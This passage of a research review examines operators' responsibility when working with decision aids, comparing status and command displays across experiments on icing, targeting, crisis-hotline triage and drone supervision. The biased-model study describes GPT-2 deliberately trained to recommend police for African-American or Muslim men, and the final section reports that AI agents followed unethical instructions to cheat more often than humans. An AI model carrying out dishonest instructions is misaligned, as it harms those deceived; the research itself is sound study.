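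The same problem remains when the aid makes mistakes. If the aid on the warship is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and the operator corrects it each time, the operator's share is 0.08. An operator who presses the wrong button in a random 1 per cent of cases has the same share. The formula measures how much decisions vary independently of the advice, whether the cause is good judgement or carelessness.

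Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated a share of zero for a real job. At an Israeli dairy, an alert tells the control-room operator that a milk tank is empty, and the operator starts the cleaning process. Occasionally a faulty sensor sets off a false alert while the tank still contains milk, and the detergent ruins the milk. False alerts are so rare that even when an operator suspects one, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the tank is empty. Cleaning a tank that contains milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary inspection costs 750. For an operator who suspects a false alert, the expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for obeying the alert and 748 for inspecting the tank. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator has no share in the decision.

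The researchers then described a case to five employees in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator they asked thought the operator in the story had little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker held that operator fully responsible. Douer and colleagues treat this as a sign that observers blame operators too much, though they call the answers anecdotal. But the supervisor reasoned that the operator could have called to ask about the tank, since in the story the supervisor had filled it half an hour earlier. The researchers' calculation leaves out this option. It compares only obeying the alert with leaving the control room to inspect the tank, and a call would presumably have been much easier than an inspection.

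A share of zero does not show that an operator is blameless, because moral responsibility also depends on what the operator knew and could have done. Even other measures of causal responsibility can give the opposite answer. One that Douer and Meyer describe, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made a difference. For an operator with the final say, N is zero, so both radiologists would score 1. Douer and Meyer set this measure aside because it applies to a single known event, whereas a designer needs an average over many possible events.

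An investigator has to assess a single event. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) accept that their average cannot be applied to one event and add two measures that can. The first is the operator's share of the information behind the decision. It compares the estimate a rational operator would reach from all the evidence with the estimates they would reach from the aid's evidence alone and from their own evidence alone. The closer the full estimate is to the one based on the aid, the smaller the operator's share. The second is how reasonable the action was, given everything the operator knew. It is 1 for the action with the highest expected value and falls towards zero for worse ones.

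In one example, an aid flags an event. The warning alone would make the probability of a real problem 72 per cent, the operator's own evidence alone would make it 1 per cent, and the two combined make it 8 per cent. The operator dismisses the warning, and the problem turns out to be real. The operator supplied 79 per cent of the information and made a serious mistake, but the decision scores 1 for reasonableness.

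These measures can distinguish the two radiologists because the careful one supplied information, even when it agreed with the aid's, and the one who never looked supplied none. But an investigator would have to reconstruct what each radiologist saw and how much weight it deserved, which is much harder than counting how often each overrode the aid.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to earlier methods that tend to blame people more if they contributed more. They consider an AI that decides alone when it is confident and refers other cases to a person. If the AI decides a case wrongly and the person would have made the same mistake, referring the case would have changed nothing. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer of the referral rule responsible, because they think a responsible system should always consider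 asking for help. They were criticising other formulas, but their objection also applies to treating an operator's share as a measure of blame, because the share is calculated from what operators did in the past, not from what they should have done.

### Status and command output

The formula doesn't depend on how the aid words its output. In the experiments, the red indicator meant "defective", which is a status, but rejecting the item was the only response that fitted it. If students had responded the same way to the word "reject", their share would have been the same. The experiments did not test whether the wording changed how students responded.

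A status display can give the operator a larger share than a command display if it leaves more than one response open. Suppose a display reports a threat half the time. The crew waits if there is no threat. If there is one, they evade it half the time and fire half the time, for reasons not included in the display's data. The entropy of their decision is 1.5 bits, and 0.5 bits remain once we know the status, so the crew's share is one third. If a command display shows them whether to evade or fire and they always comply, their share is zero.

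Douer and Meyer find that an operator who must authorise each shot has the same share of the decision in the model as one who must intervene to stop it, provided that both have the same information and make the same choices. But the model does not include time pressure, so it leaves out the risk that a distracted operator will miss the chance to veto.

A larger share is not always an improvement. Low-ability students had a share of 77 per cent and a combined d′ of 1.1 with the weak aid, compared with 46 per cent and 2.0 with the strong one. A designer could increase the operator's share by making the aid worse. The share can rise without making decisions worse only if the operator has something the aid lacks, such as an independent source of information or a better understanding of which action to take.

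## Experiments on decisions when the aid is wrong

Douer and Meyer's formula gives the same result for "defective" and "reject" only if people respond to both in the same way. Since 1990, several research teams have tested whether people do. Most gave one group a status display and another a command display, made the aid wrong part of the time and compared the two groups' decisions. The experiments measured how well people decided but did not measure how responsible they felt.

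### Early comparisons

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), Crocoll and Coury asked people to identify aircraft with an aid that sometimes made mistakes. One group saw the aid's assessment of the aircraft, another saw a recommendation, and a third saw both. The aid's mistakes harmed decisions more among people who saw only the recommendation than among those who saw only the assessment. One explanation is that people who have only an assessment must still work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something does not fit.

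*Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems*, from 1992, examines how easily people can read the two formats and act on them. Participants did a flight control task while responding to one to four indicators in either a status or a command format. The formats can call for opposite movements. A pointer above the centre of a status indicator might mean that the aircraft is too high and the pilot should descend, while the same pointer on a command indicator would mean "go up".

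Participants did better at identifying an indicator's state with the status format, but neither format had an advantage when they had to correct that state by hand. This counts against the idea that people always act more easily on a command, though the step from "too high" to "go down" takes almost no thought. A command display is more useful where that step is hard, as it is when responding to ice.

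The results also suggested that a consistent relation between displays and controls may matter more than the most natural relation for each display. In a cockpit where some pointers show an error and others show a correction, the pilot has to move towards some pointers and away from others. Mixing status and command displays could therefore cause mistakes even if every display is accurate.

### The icing experiment

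Sarter and Schroeder's comparison of icing displays, published in 2001 and also described by Bragg and colleagues, tested 27 commercial pilots in a realistic simulator. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and not at all in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had the status display and nine had the command display. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time.

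Accurate information from either display helped pilots, but inaccurate information did harm. The stall rate was 30 per cent without an aid. For the two displays combined, it was 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Sarter and Schroeder found that inaccurate information did the most harm when it came from the command display and when the pilot faced an unfamiliar kind of icing.

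The recoveries for wing ice and tail ice are nearly opposite, so a pilot who believed an aid that confused the two would do almost exactly the wrong thing. Pilots had some evidence of their own, because the simulator moved and reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls that comes with icing. But this was much harder to interpret than the gauges in Skitka's experiment, which her students knew were always right. Some of the pilots who followed the aid into a stall may therefore have judged the evidence they had reasonably.

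The stall rates allow a rough estimate of whether the aid was worth having. For an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time, the average stall rate would be:

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%

This is worse than the 30 per cent for pilots with no aid. On the same figures, the aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. The estimate depends on pilots treating a more accurate aid in the same way, but they would probably trust it more, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

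Sarter co-wrote two accounts of this experiment that give different advice. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues would still use command displays in an emergency such as a stall. That is plausible for a very accurate aid, but with the aid these pilots had, the emergency often resulted from following the display.

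The experiment cannot show why commands did more harm. The command display left out the location of the ice, so the harm may have come from the instruction itself or from the missing diagnosis. A fourth group given both displays, like the third group in Crocoll and Coury's experiment, would have helped separate these explanations.

### How often the aid is wrong

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) examined whether the harm from a wrong recommendation depends on how reliable the aid usually is. In a simulated military command task, participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended matches, ranging from a full list in order of priority to a single best choice. The aids were right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time.

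When the aids were right, people decided faster with them than by hand. When the aids were 80 per cent reliable, their mistakes reduced the accuracy of decisions more with all three aids that made recommendations than with the one that only organised information. When the aids were 60 per cent reliable, their mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds.

The advantage of the information display therefore appeared only with the more reliable aid. This is probably because people who seldom see an aid fail have less reason to check it, and they can follow a recommendation without looking at the information behind it. If so, each mistake by a command display becomes more dangerous as the aid improves. A more reliable aid can still do less harm overall because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 decisions could do less harm than one that is wrong once in ten,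 even if operators catch none of the first aid's mistakes and half of the second's.

The aids in this experiment and the icing experiment were wrong in 20 to 40 per cent of cases, far more often than anyone would tolerate in a product. Experimenters use such high error rates because a session lasts only a few hours, and few participants would see a mistake by an aid that was wrong once in 1,000 decisions. But people tend to be worse at detecting an aid's first failure than later ones. Participants who see mistakes every few minutes learn to look for them. An operator whose aid has worked for a year has had no such warning, so these experiments may underestimate how readily that operator would accept a mistake.

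### Combining the experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected that as an aid took over more of a task, people would perform better and have less work while it functioned, but perform worse when it failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this to trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

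Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at zero, and again by how well people did. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. The team used Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the two rankings agreed, then averaged the results across experiments.

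The average tau was 0.51 for performance while the aid worked (16 experiments), −0.34 for performance after it broke down (nine experiments), and −0.29 for situation awareness (11 experiments). Situation awareness is roughly an operator's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next. All three averages differed significantly from zero, so they fitted the expected trade-off. Individual experiments varied a great deal. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved with more automation.

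The team then looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from information analysis to action selection, the step from a status display to a command display. The average was 0.68 for performance with a working aid and −0.90 after a breakdown. They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once an aid takes over some or all of the choice of action. They attributed this to people keeping better track of a situation when they have to choose the actions themselves.

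The tau of −0.90 is weaker evidence against command displays than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their taus were −0.82 and −1, and Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, another of the four researchers, had worked on both. Crocoll and Coury's experiment, the icing experiment and Rovira's are also among the six, but they don't contribute to the −0.90 because the analysis uses them only as evidence about what happens while the aid works.

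The three earlier experiments are not included in that figure because the team counted only complete breakdowns, in which the aid stops and the operator has to do the task by hand. In those experiments, the aid kept running but gave wrong information. After a breakdown, operators know they have lost the aid, but they may struggle to resume a task they have lost track of. When the advice is wrong, they first have to realise that it is wrong. A pilot could be good at flying without the aid and still follow a bad instruction from it.

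Wrong advice also enters the meta-analysis through situation awareness, because the team treated errors of omission and commission as signs of poor awareness. The step to action selection made no obvious difference to situation awareness. Three of the six experiments measured it, with taus of −0.71, 0 and 0. Their average of −0.24 is slightly weaker than the average for all 11 experiments.

Ranking the results also hides how much each display contributed. Suppose an experiment compares manual work, a status display and a command display. Tau is 0.82 whether both displays improve performance equally or only the command display improves it. A high value can therefore mean that people did better with any aid than with none. Ranks also treat a small but statistically significant improvement the same as a large one.

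The team recommended that designers keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. They also warned that no degree of automation brings the benefits without the drawbacks. This advice about breakdowns is reasonable, but the case against command displays that give wrong advice still depends mainly on the individual experiments.

### Whether the pattern holds in complex work

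Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that most of these experiments tested students on simple tasks learned in a few hours. Only four of the 18 tested anyone other than students. In one, military personnel did a task outside their expertise, and in another, active-duty military personnel did a futuristic task that overlapped only partly with their work. The other two were the icing experiment with commercial pilots and an experiment with air traffic controllers.

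These four experiments show no consistent pattern. Their tau values for performance with a working aid were −0.82, 0, 0 and 1. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may help people who design simple work, but they see little evidence that it applies to complex work. They add that leaving out the four experiments would probably make the meta-analysis's predictions look better.

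They also doubt that real systems fit on a scale from less to more automation. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration described several airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later abandoned them. Pilots switch on the autopilot, the flight director and the automatic throttle in different combinations, so the airlines found that the levels could not be ranked in a single order.

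Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison uses the same measures as the meta-analysis, so the icing experiment appears only as a case in which automation improved performance. Their table leaves out the finding most relevant to command displays, that professional pilots given wrong information did worse than unaided pilots, and worst with commands. The experiment therefore provides at least one result on wrong advice from skilled people doing a realistic task, although only nine pilots used each display.

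Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system helped with the procedures, and the researchers varied how much of the work it did. The crews' situation awareness rose as the system did more, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with failures.

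Wickens and colleagues reply that the aid in this experiment never failed. A valve in the plant did not close, but the procedure system kept working. They think an aid designed to help with such faults might well help more when it does more. To test their prediction, the researchers would have had to switch the system off, make it suggest a wrong step, or make it fail to report a critical problem.

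They also criticise how the researchers measured situation awareness. Crews judged how important various readings were for the state of the plant, and an experienced operator could answer correctly from general knowledge without knowing whether a particular valve was open at that moment. The crews' own opinions fitted the predicted trade-off better, because crews reported more problems with being "out of the loop", meaning less involved in what the system was doing, when there was more automation.

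Wickens and colleagues also note that the study had eight crews in each order of testing, which may have been too few to detect a real difference in how the crews handled failures. They add that the researchers did not measure routine performance and so could not compare it with performance during a failure. Still, they accept that few studies of real operators in complex settings existed when they did the meta-analysis, and that the question remains open.

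Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Jamieson and Skraaning have since pointed out that an aid often depends on sensors and equipment that can fail while the aid itself works as designed. This happened at the dairy, where a faulty sensor caused the false alerts. The operator still received wrong information, so an experiment on wrong advice could include such cases. The nuclear experiment did not, because its crews faced a fault in the plant with an aid that could help them deal with it. Its results are therefore encouraging about skilled crews using a working aid, but provide little evidence of how the same crews would treat a wrong instruction.

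Comparisons involving professionals in realistic settings are still uncommon, but *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes one in which 32 pilots used different kinds of support to make decisions about diverting a flight.

### Flags and recommendations from a biased model

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2021 online experiment that tested the two kinds of output on many more people, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, they chose between sending medical help and calling the police, with instructions to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American,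 and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

Just over a fifth of the participants had no aid. The others saw output from one of two versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often if the man was African-American or Muslim. The other version was equally likely to suggest calling the police whatever his race or religion.

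Some participants received a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag for the same calls, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the first group received a recommendation to send it and the second group saw no flag.

Without an aid, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. The biased recommendations changed this, and Adam and colleagues measured the change with odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means the odds are the same for both groups.

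Among clinicians who received biased recommendations, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion was not mentioned. Among non-experts, the corresponding odds ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. Among participants who received biased flags instead, all four ratios were between 0.79 and 1.12, and none differed significantly from 1.

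Adam and colleagues analysed each group separately, but a significant effect in one group and none in another does not prove that the groups differ. Their confidence intervals do allow a rough comparison. The difference between recommendations and flags is fairly clear for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts. For African-American men, the difference could still be due to chance.

The researchers also calculated how much a suggestion to call the police, in either form, raised the odds that a participant would do so:

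| Participants | Model | Recommendation to call the police | Flag for risk of violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Unbiased | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians | Biased | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | Unbiased | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts | Biased | 3.82 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise call the police in 30 per cent of cases, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise this to about 55 per cent, and a ratio of 0.87 would lower it to about 27 per cent. All four ratios for recommendations were clearly above 1. Among the ratios for flags, only the 1.57 for clinicians with the unbiased model differed significantly from 1.

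Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people free to use their own judgement and correct for the model's mistakes. However, people also followed flags less when the model was unbiased, and non-experts took little notice of flags from either model. Flags may have protected non-experts from the biased model only because they ignored flags in general, in which case showing them nothing would have worked just as well.

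The clinicians' results are better evidence that people used their judgement, because clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent and the biased model's not at all. The biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and Adam and colleagues think clinicians may have found this unreasonable. But the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that clinicians could tell good flags from bad ones.

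The results do not show which kind of output led to better decisions overall, because the researchers compared how often people called the police for different groups of men and did not mark individual decisions as right or wrong. Sending the police to a man who is not violent can put him at risk, and medical staff can be in danger if they are sent to a man who is. People who pay less attention to flags may call the police unnecessarily less often but send medical staff to violent men more often.

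This experiment comes closer than the icing experiment to isolating the effect of naming an action. The instructions linked violence to the police, so a flag for violence and a recommendation to call the police called for the same response, but people followed the recommendation more. Naming the action can therefore matter even when the status leaves little doubt about what to do. Participants in the flag groups also saw no message when the model favoured medical help, which could have contributed to the result if they paid less attention to an aid that often showed nothing.

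Biased recommendations biased the decisions of clinicians and non-experts in much the same way, although choosing between an ambulance and the police is not a purely medical judgement. Participants also made these choices online, about fictitious patients. The summaries stated race and religion, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, a voice or a picture might have brought out prejudices that the text did not, so they can't rule out that participants were already biased before seeing any advice.

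Participants saw one brief message from GPT-2 for each call. Current models can give reasons for a warning and answer questions about it. A flag with a convincing explanation might influence people as much as a recommendation did in this experiment, or the explanation might give them something to check. To test this, researchers would need to vary the explanation separately from whether the message names an action.

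## Experiments on how responsible operators feel

Most researchers who study felt responsibility ask people how responsible they felt after making decisions with an aid or on someone else's orders.

### When the aid leaves only one choice

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people each oversaw ten delivery drone flights. They watched a 40-second video of each flight, along with readings such as wind speed, altitude and battery level. Thirty seconds in, a sound warned them of a problem, such as a broken camera or an obstacle ahead. When the video ended, they had seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, or to reject them all.

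One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never removed it, so people with one selectable action only had to click on it. In the tenth flight, the researchers made every action lead to a crash so that everyone would have at least one crash to judge. They then asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

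People with one selectable action felt less responsible than people in any other group, but how responsible people felt did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six. Accuracy in the first nine flights was highest with one action and did not differ significantly among the other three groups. An aid could therefore remove four of the six options without making people feel less responsible, but removing them did not clearly improve decisions.

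The crash was staged and nobody could have saved the drone, yet people offered two or more actions felt responsible for it. Having some actions that looked plausible seems to have been enough. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering operators choices that make no difference. The option to reject every action was arguably one of these, since it could not save the drone either, and people used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

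The groups also reached the final flight with different experiences. People who had only one action to choose had almost always saved the drone by clicking it, so for most of them the final flight was probably the first time the aid had failed. Many people in the other groups had already crashed drones through their own mistakes, and may have assumed they had made another. An aid that also failed in some earlier flights would help separate the effect of having no choice from the surprise of a first failure.

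It is unclear whether people with one action held the AI more responsible. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI and its developer did not change between groups. But the results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six in how they rated the AI, though not the developer. Faas and colleagues write only that ratings of the AI "varied more" with one action, which could mean that people disagreed more rather than that they blamed the AI more. If Cummings is right, responsibility should shift towards the computer. But if ratings of the AI stayed the same, people felt less responsible without holding the AI or its developer more responsible.

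*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports from the same experiment that people restricted to one action also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and that both differences grew over the ten flights. Among people who had a choice, each extra point on the seven-point scale for autonomy went with about five percentage points more correct answers. This may be because people who feel in charge try harder, or because people who keep saving the drone come to feel in charge.

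Greying out five of the six actions restricts operators more than an ordinary command display does. The experiment had no group that saw one action recommended but could still select all six, so it cannot show whether a recommendation alone would have had the same effect.

### How researchers measure the sense of agency

People may not report their feelings of responsibility accurately, because they want to look good or prefer to take credit for successes. Many researchers therefore add an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome. This measure relies on an effect called intentional binding. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) explain in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* that the interval between a voluntary action and its outcome seems shorter than the interval between a similar involuntary movement and the same outcome.

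In a typical experiment, a person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay in milliseconds. The strength of binding is:

binding = actual delay − estimated delay

If the tone comes after 500 milliseconds and the person estimates 380, the binding is 120 milliseconds. People are poor at judging such short delays, so researchers compare averages between conditions rather than rely on single estimates. They interpret stronger binding as a stronger sense of agency. Berberian and colleagues used this method in a flight simulator and found that the sense of agency fell as automation increased.

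Intentional binding and direct questions can produce different results for the same event. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, analysed data from 47 people who played a computer game. A player pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a character moved that way to win or lose points. In some rounds players chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

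Binding occurred between the key press and the computer's voice, but not between the voice and the character's movement, whichever kind of key the player pressed. When the researchers asked players whether they had caused the movement, most said yes if they had chosen the direction and no if they had pressed the space bar. These answers reflected their actual control better than the binding did, because the space bar gave them no control over the direction.

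One explanation is that binding depends mainly on the movement and its immediate effect, while a considered answer also reflects the situation, such as who chose the action and what the person knew. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) note in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* that the binding method stops working if the outcome comes more than about four seconds after the action. A missile strike, a course of treatment or a refused benefit claim takes much longer to have its effect, so experiments on such decisions measure binding to a tone instead. A person may feel that they caused the tone without feeling responsible for a death. Direct questions come closer to measuring what Cummings means by a moral buffer, though people may not answer them candidly.

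### A risk scale and a recommendation compared

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, report a small experiment that compared felt responsibility with a status display and with a command display. Thirty-one cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators who watched a radar screen and decided whether to attack. In the hard trials, an enemy was close to allied troops. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If the cadet attacked, the enemy would die, but so might 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability between 10 and 50 per cent that depended on their distance. The expected loss from attacking is the number of allies at risk, N, multiplied by that probability, p:

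expected loss = N × p

With 20 allies at a risk of 20 per cent, attacking would lead to four allied deaths on average, fewer than holding fire, but with 30 allies at the same risk it would lead to six, more than holding fire. The other two thirds of the trials were easy because either no enemy or no ally was within range.

Each cadet did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the computer only marked the area around the enemy. At the next, it added a status display, a coloured scale showing the risk to allies. At the highest, it replaced the scale with a command display, a highlighted "yes" or "no" recommending whichever choice had the lower expected loss. After each block of 45 trials, the cadets rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100.

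| Help from the computer | Felt responsibility | Choices with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Marked area only | 84 | 94.1% |
| Risk scale | 72 | 92.6% |
| Yes/no recommendation | 59 | 95.8% |

Cadets felt significantly less responsible with either the scale or the recommendation than with the marked area alone. The difference between the scale and the recommendation was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). It could be due to chance, but an experiment with 31 people could also easily miss a real difference of this size. If the averages are right, adding the scale (a status display) reduced felt responsibility, and replacing it with the recommendation (a command display) reduced it by about as much again.

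The cadets chose the option with the lowest expected loss significantly more often with the recommendation than with the risk scale. They therefore felt least responsible when their decisions were best by this standard. The recommended option always had the lowest expected loss, so the experiment does not show whether cadets who felt less responsible would have been more likely to follow a wrong recommendation.

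The ratings have other limits. Each rating covered a whole block of 45 decisions, only 15 of which were hard. Even the lowest average was well above the middle of the rating scale. The cadets did not see the risk scale alongside the recommendation, so the command display, like the one in the icing experiment, both named an action and left out information. Salatino and colleagues do not mention varying the order of the blocks. If every cadet started with the least help and ended with the most, boredom or fatigue could explain part of the decline.

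Intentional binding did not change with the kind of help. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the three conditions were too similar to affect it. In all three, the cadets pressed the same keys and heard the same tone, which did not indicate whether anyone had died.

### Aggressive advice, cautious advice and time pressure

The same researchers then varied the AI's advice in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), where cadets did a similar task with no AI, an "aggressive" AI or a "conservative" AI. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally hard trials. They felt less responsible with either AI than with none, so the effect did not depend on the AI encouraging attacks.

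This time, binding was stronger in hard trials than in easy ones, which suggests a stronger sense of agency. This does not contradict the lower ratings of responsibility, which were found when cadets had an AI. A cadet could feel more involved in a hard decision than in an easy one, and still feel less responsible for both with an AI's advice.

It does conflict with *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, where binding was weaker in the hard trials, at 119 milliseconds compared with about 146 in the easy ones. Salatino and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in that experiment's software may have spread the short and long delays unevenly across the types of trial. They calculated binding from the average delay of 500 milliseconds, so if the hard trials had more long delays, binding would have seemed weaker in them. Ratings of responsibility, which did not depend on these delays, fell in both experiments.

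In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested 36 cadets and officers, who had either four or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. The situations now included civilians and infrastructure. After each decision, participants saw a picture of the outcome and rated their responsibility on the same scale from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69 with an AI's recommendation and 75 without one, and 71 with four seconds to decide and 73 with 15.

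These differences were statistically significant but small. The AI's 6-point effect is 3 per cent of the scale, while the recommendation in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* had an effect of 13 per cent. The effect may be small because participants reviewed the situation before they saw the recommendation, so many may already have formed a view. They also gave a rating after every decision, which may have reminded them that the decision was theirs. Time pressure reduced felt responsibility mainly in the hard cases. Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI, but the only factor they report as affecting how often people attacked is the type of situation.

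### How far a recommendation resembles an order

Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist who also worked on the cadet experiments, has used real orders to test whether people displace responsibility onto an authority, as Bandura's theory suggests. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard had 36 women take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful electric shock, and earned five cents for each shock. In one condition, the agent chose freely whether to give a shock. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and decided each time whether to order one, and both earned five cents per shock.

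On average, participants rated their responsibility at 89 per cent when they chose freely, 41 per cent when they followed orders and 82 per cent when they gave them. Binding was also weaker when agents followed orders: they estimated the delay between key press and tone at 487 milliseconds, compared with 437 when they were free. Commanders' estimates were about the same whether they gave the orders or watched a free agent, so despite their high responsibility ratings, binding was no evidence that they felt they had caused the shock. Commanders ordered slightly more shocks than free agents gave, about 32 in 60 trials compared with 29.

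Following orders reduced felt responsibility by 48 per cent of the scale, compared with 13 and 3 per cent for following recommendations in the two cadet experiments that allow the comparison. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison; for example, the shocks were real and the drone strikes were not. A plausible reason for a large gap is that an order takes the decision away from the person who carries it out, while a recommendation leaves them free to refuse and gives them a reason to think that the action is right. People who accept a recommendation after weighing it up can reasonably regard the decision as their own.

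In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less responsible only when they had no alternative to choose, which fits this explanation. A recommendation is therefore probably most like an order when an operator cannot refuse it in practice, for example because a hospital disciplines doctors who override its decision aid. The formal rank of the person giving the order may matter less. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues found no significant difference in binding between people who took orders from a military officer and those who took them from a civilian.

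A computer's authority can also vary. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, cites research in which people obeyed robots in positions of authority about as much as they obeyed humans. Such a robot might reduce felt responsibility more than the highlighted "yes" or "no" that Salatino's cadets saw. But obedience is not a measure of felt responsibility, so this would need a direct test.

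Military training complicates the comparison further. In the 2020 experiments, orders weakened binding among civilian students and senior cadets, but not among privates or junior cadets. The junior cadets' binding was already weak when they were free to choose. Cadets who stayed in the military had a lower sense of agency than those who left, so the senior cadets probably did not differ from the junior ones only because people with a weak sense of agency had dropped out. If military life can weaken binding on its own, cadets may be poor subjects for testing whether an aid weakens it. This may be why the third- and fourth-year cadets in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* showed no change in binding, though it would not explain why their ratings of responsibility fell.

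### Commanding people and robots

An operator may also be an intermediary who passes someone else's decision to the machine or person that will carry it out. Caspar and colleagues examined this position in their 2022 experiments. Participants pressed a button to tell an agent whether to give a victim a shock. As commanders, they made the decision themselves, and the agent was either a person or a simple machine that pressed the shock button. As intermediaries, they passed the experimenter's orders to a human agent.

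The researchers expected commanders to have a stronger sense of agency than intermediaries. They also thought that commanding a robot might strengthen it, since people can share responsibility with another person more easily than with a machine. The experiment found neither effect, and binding did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, whether a person or a robot gave the shock. However, one of the electrical brain responses used to study reactions to the victim's pain was stronger when a robot gave the shock.

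This is weak evidence against Cummings's suggestion that people pass responsibility to a computer as they would to another member of a group. If they did so readily, commanding a robot should have affected them similarly to commanding a person, and the brain response suggests that it did not. But binding did not differ between people who decided to hurt someone and people who only passed on the decision, so it may not be sensitive enough to settle the question. Also, unlike a decision aid, the robot carried out orders and gave no advice.

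### Delegating a task to an AI

When people delegate a task to an AI, they set the aim and the machine acts, which is the reverse of receiving its advice. Experiments on delegation are still relevant because they show how people behave when an interface lets them stay vague about what they want.

In *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*, Rahwan (2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, part of a research project with the behavioural scientist Nils Köbis. People acted less honestly when they delegated tasks to an AI, and the AI followed unethical instructions more often than human agents did. According to PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI*, about 50 per cent of people stayed honest when they instructed the AI through supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples, but only 12 to 16 per cent did when they set it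 a general goal. The results were very similar among people who had a choice and decided to delegate.

A general goal may make cheating easier because people can benefit from it without having to ask for it. Didion and colleagues' game offers some support for this, since players who gave an unspecific instruction mostly denied that they had caused the result. But the space bar gave those players no control over the direction, whereas someone who tells an AI to maximise profit can often foresee how it will do so. The cheating rates also measure only behaviour, so they do not show that people who set a goal felt less responsible than people who gave examples, although that could be one reason why more of them cheated.

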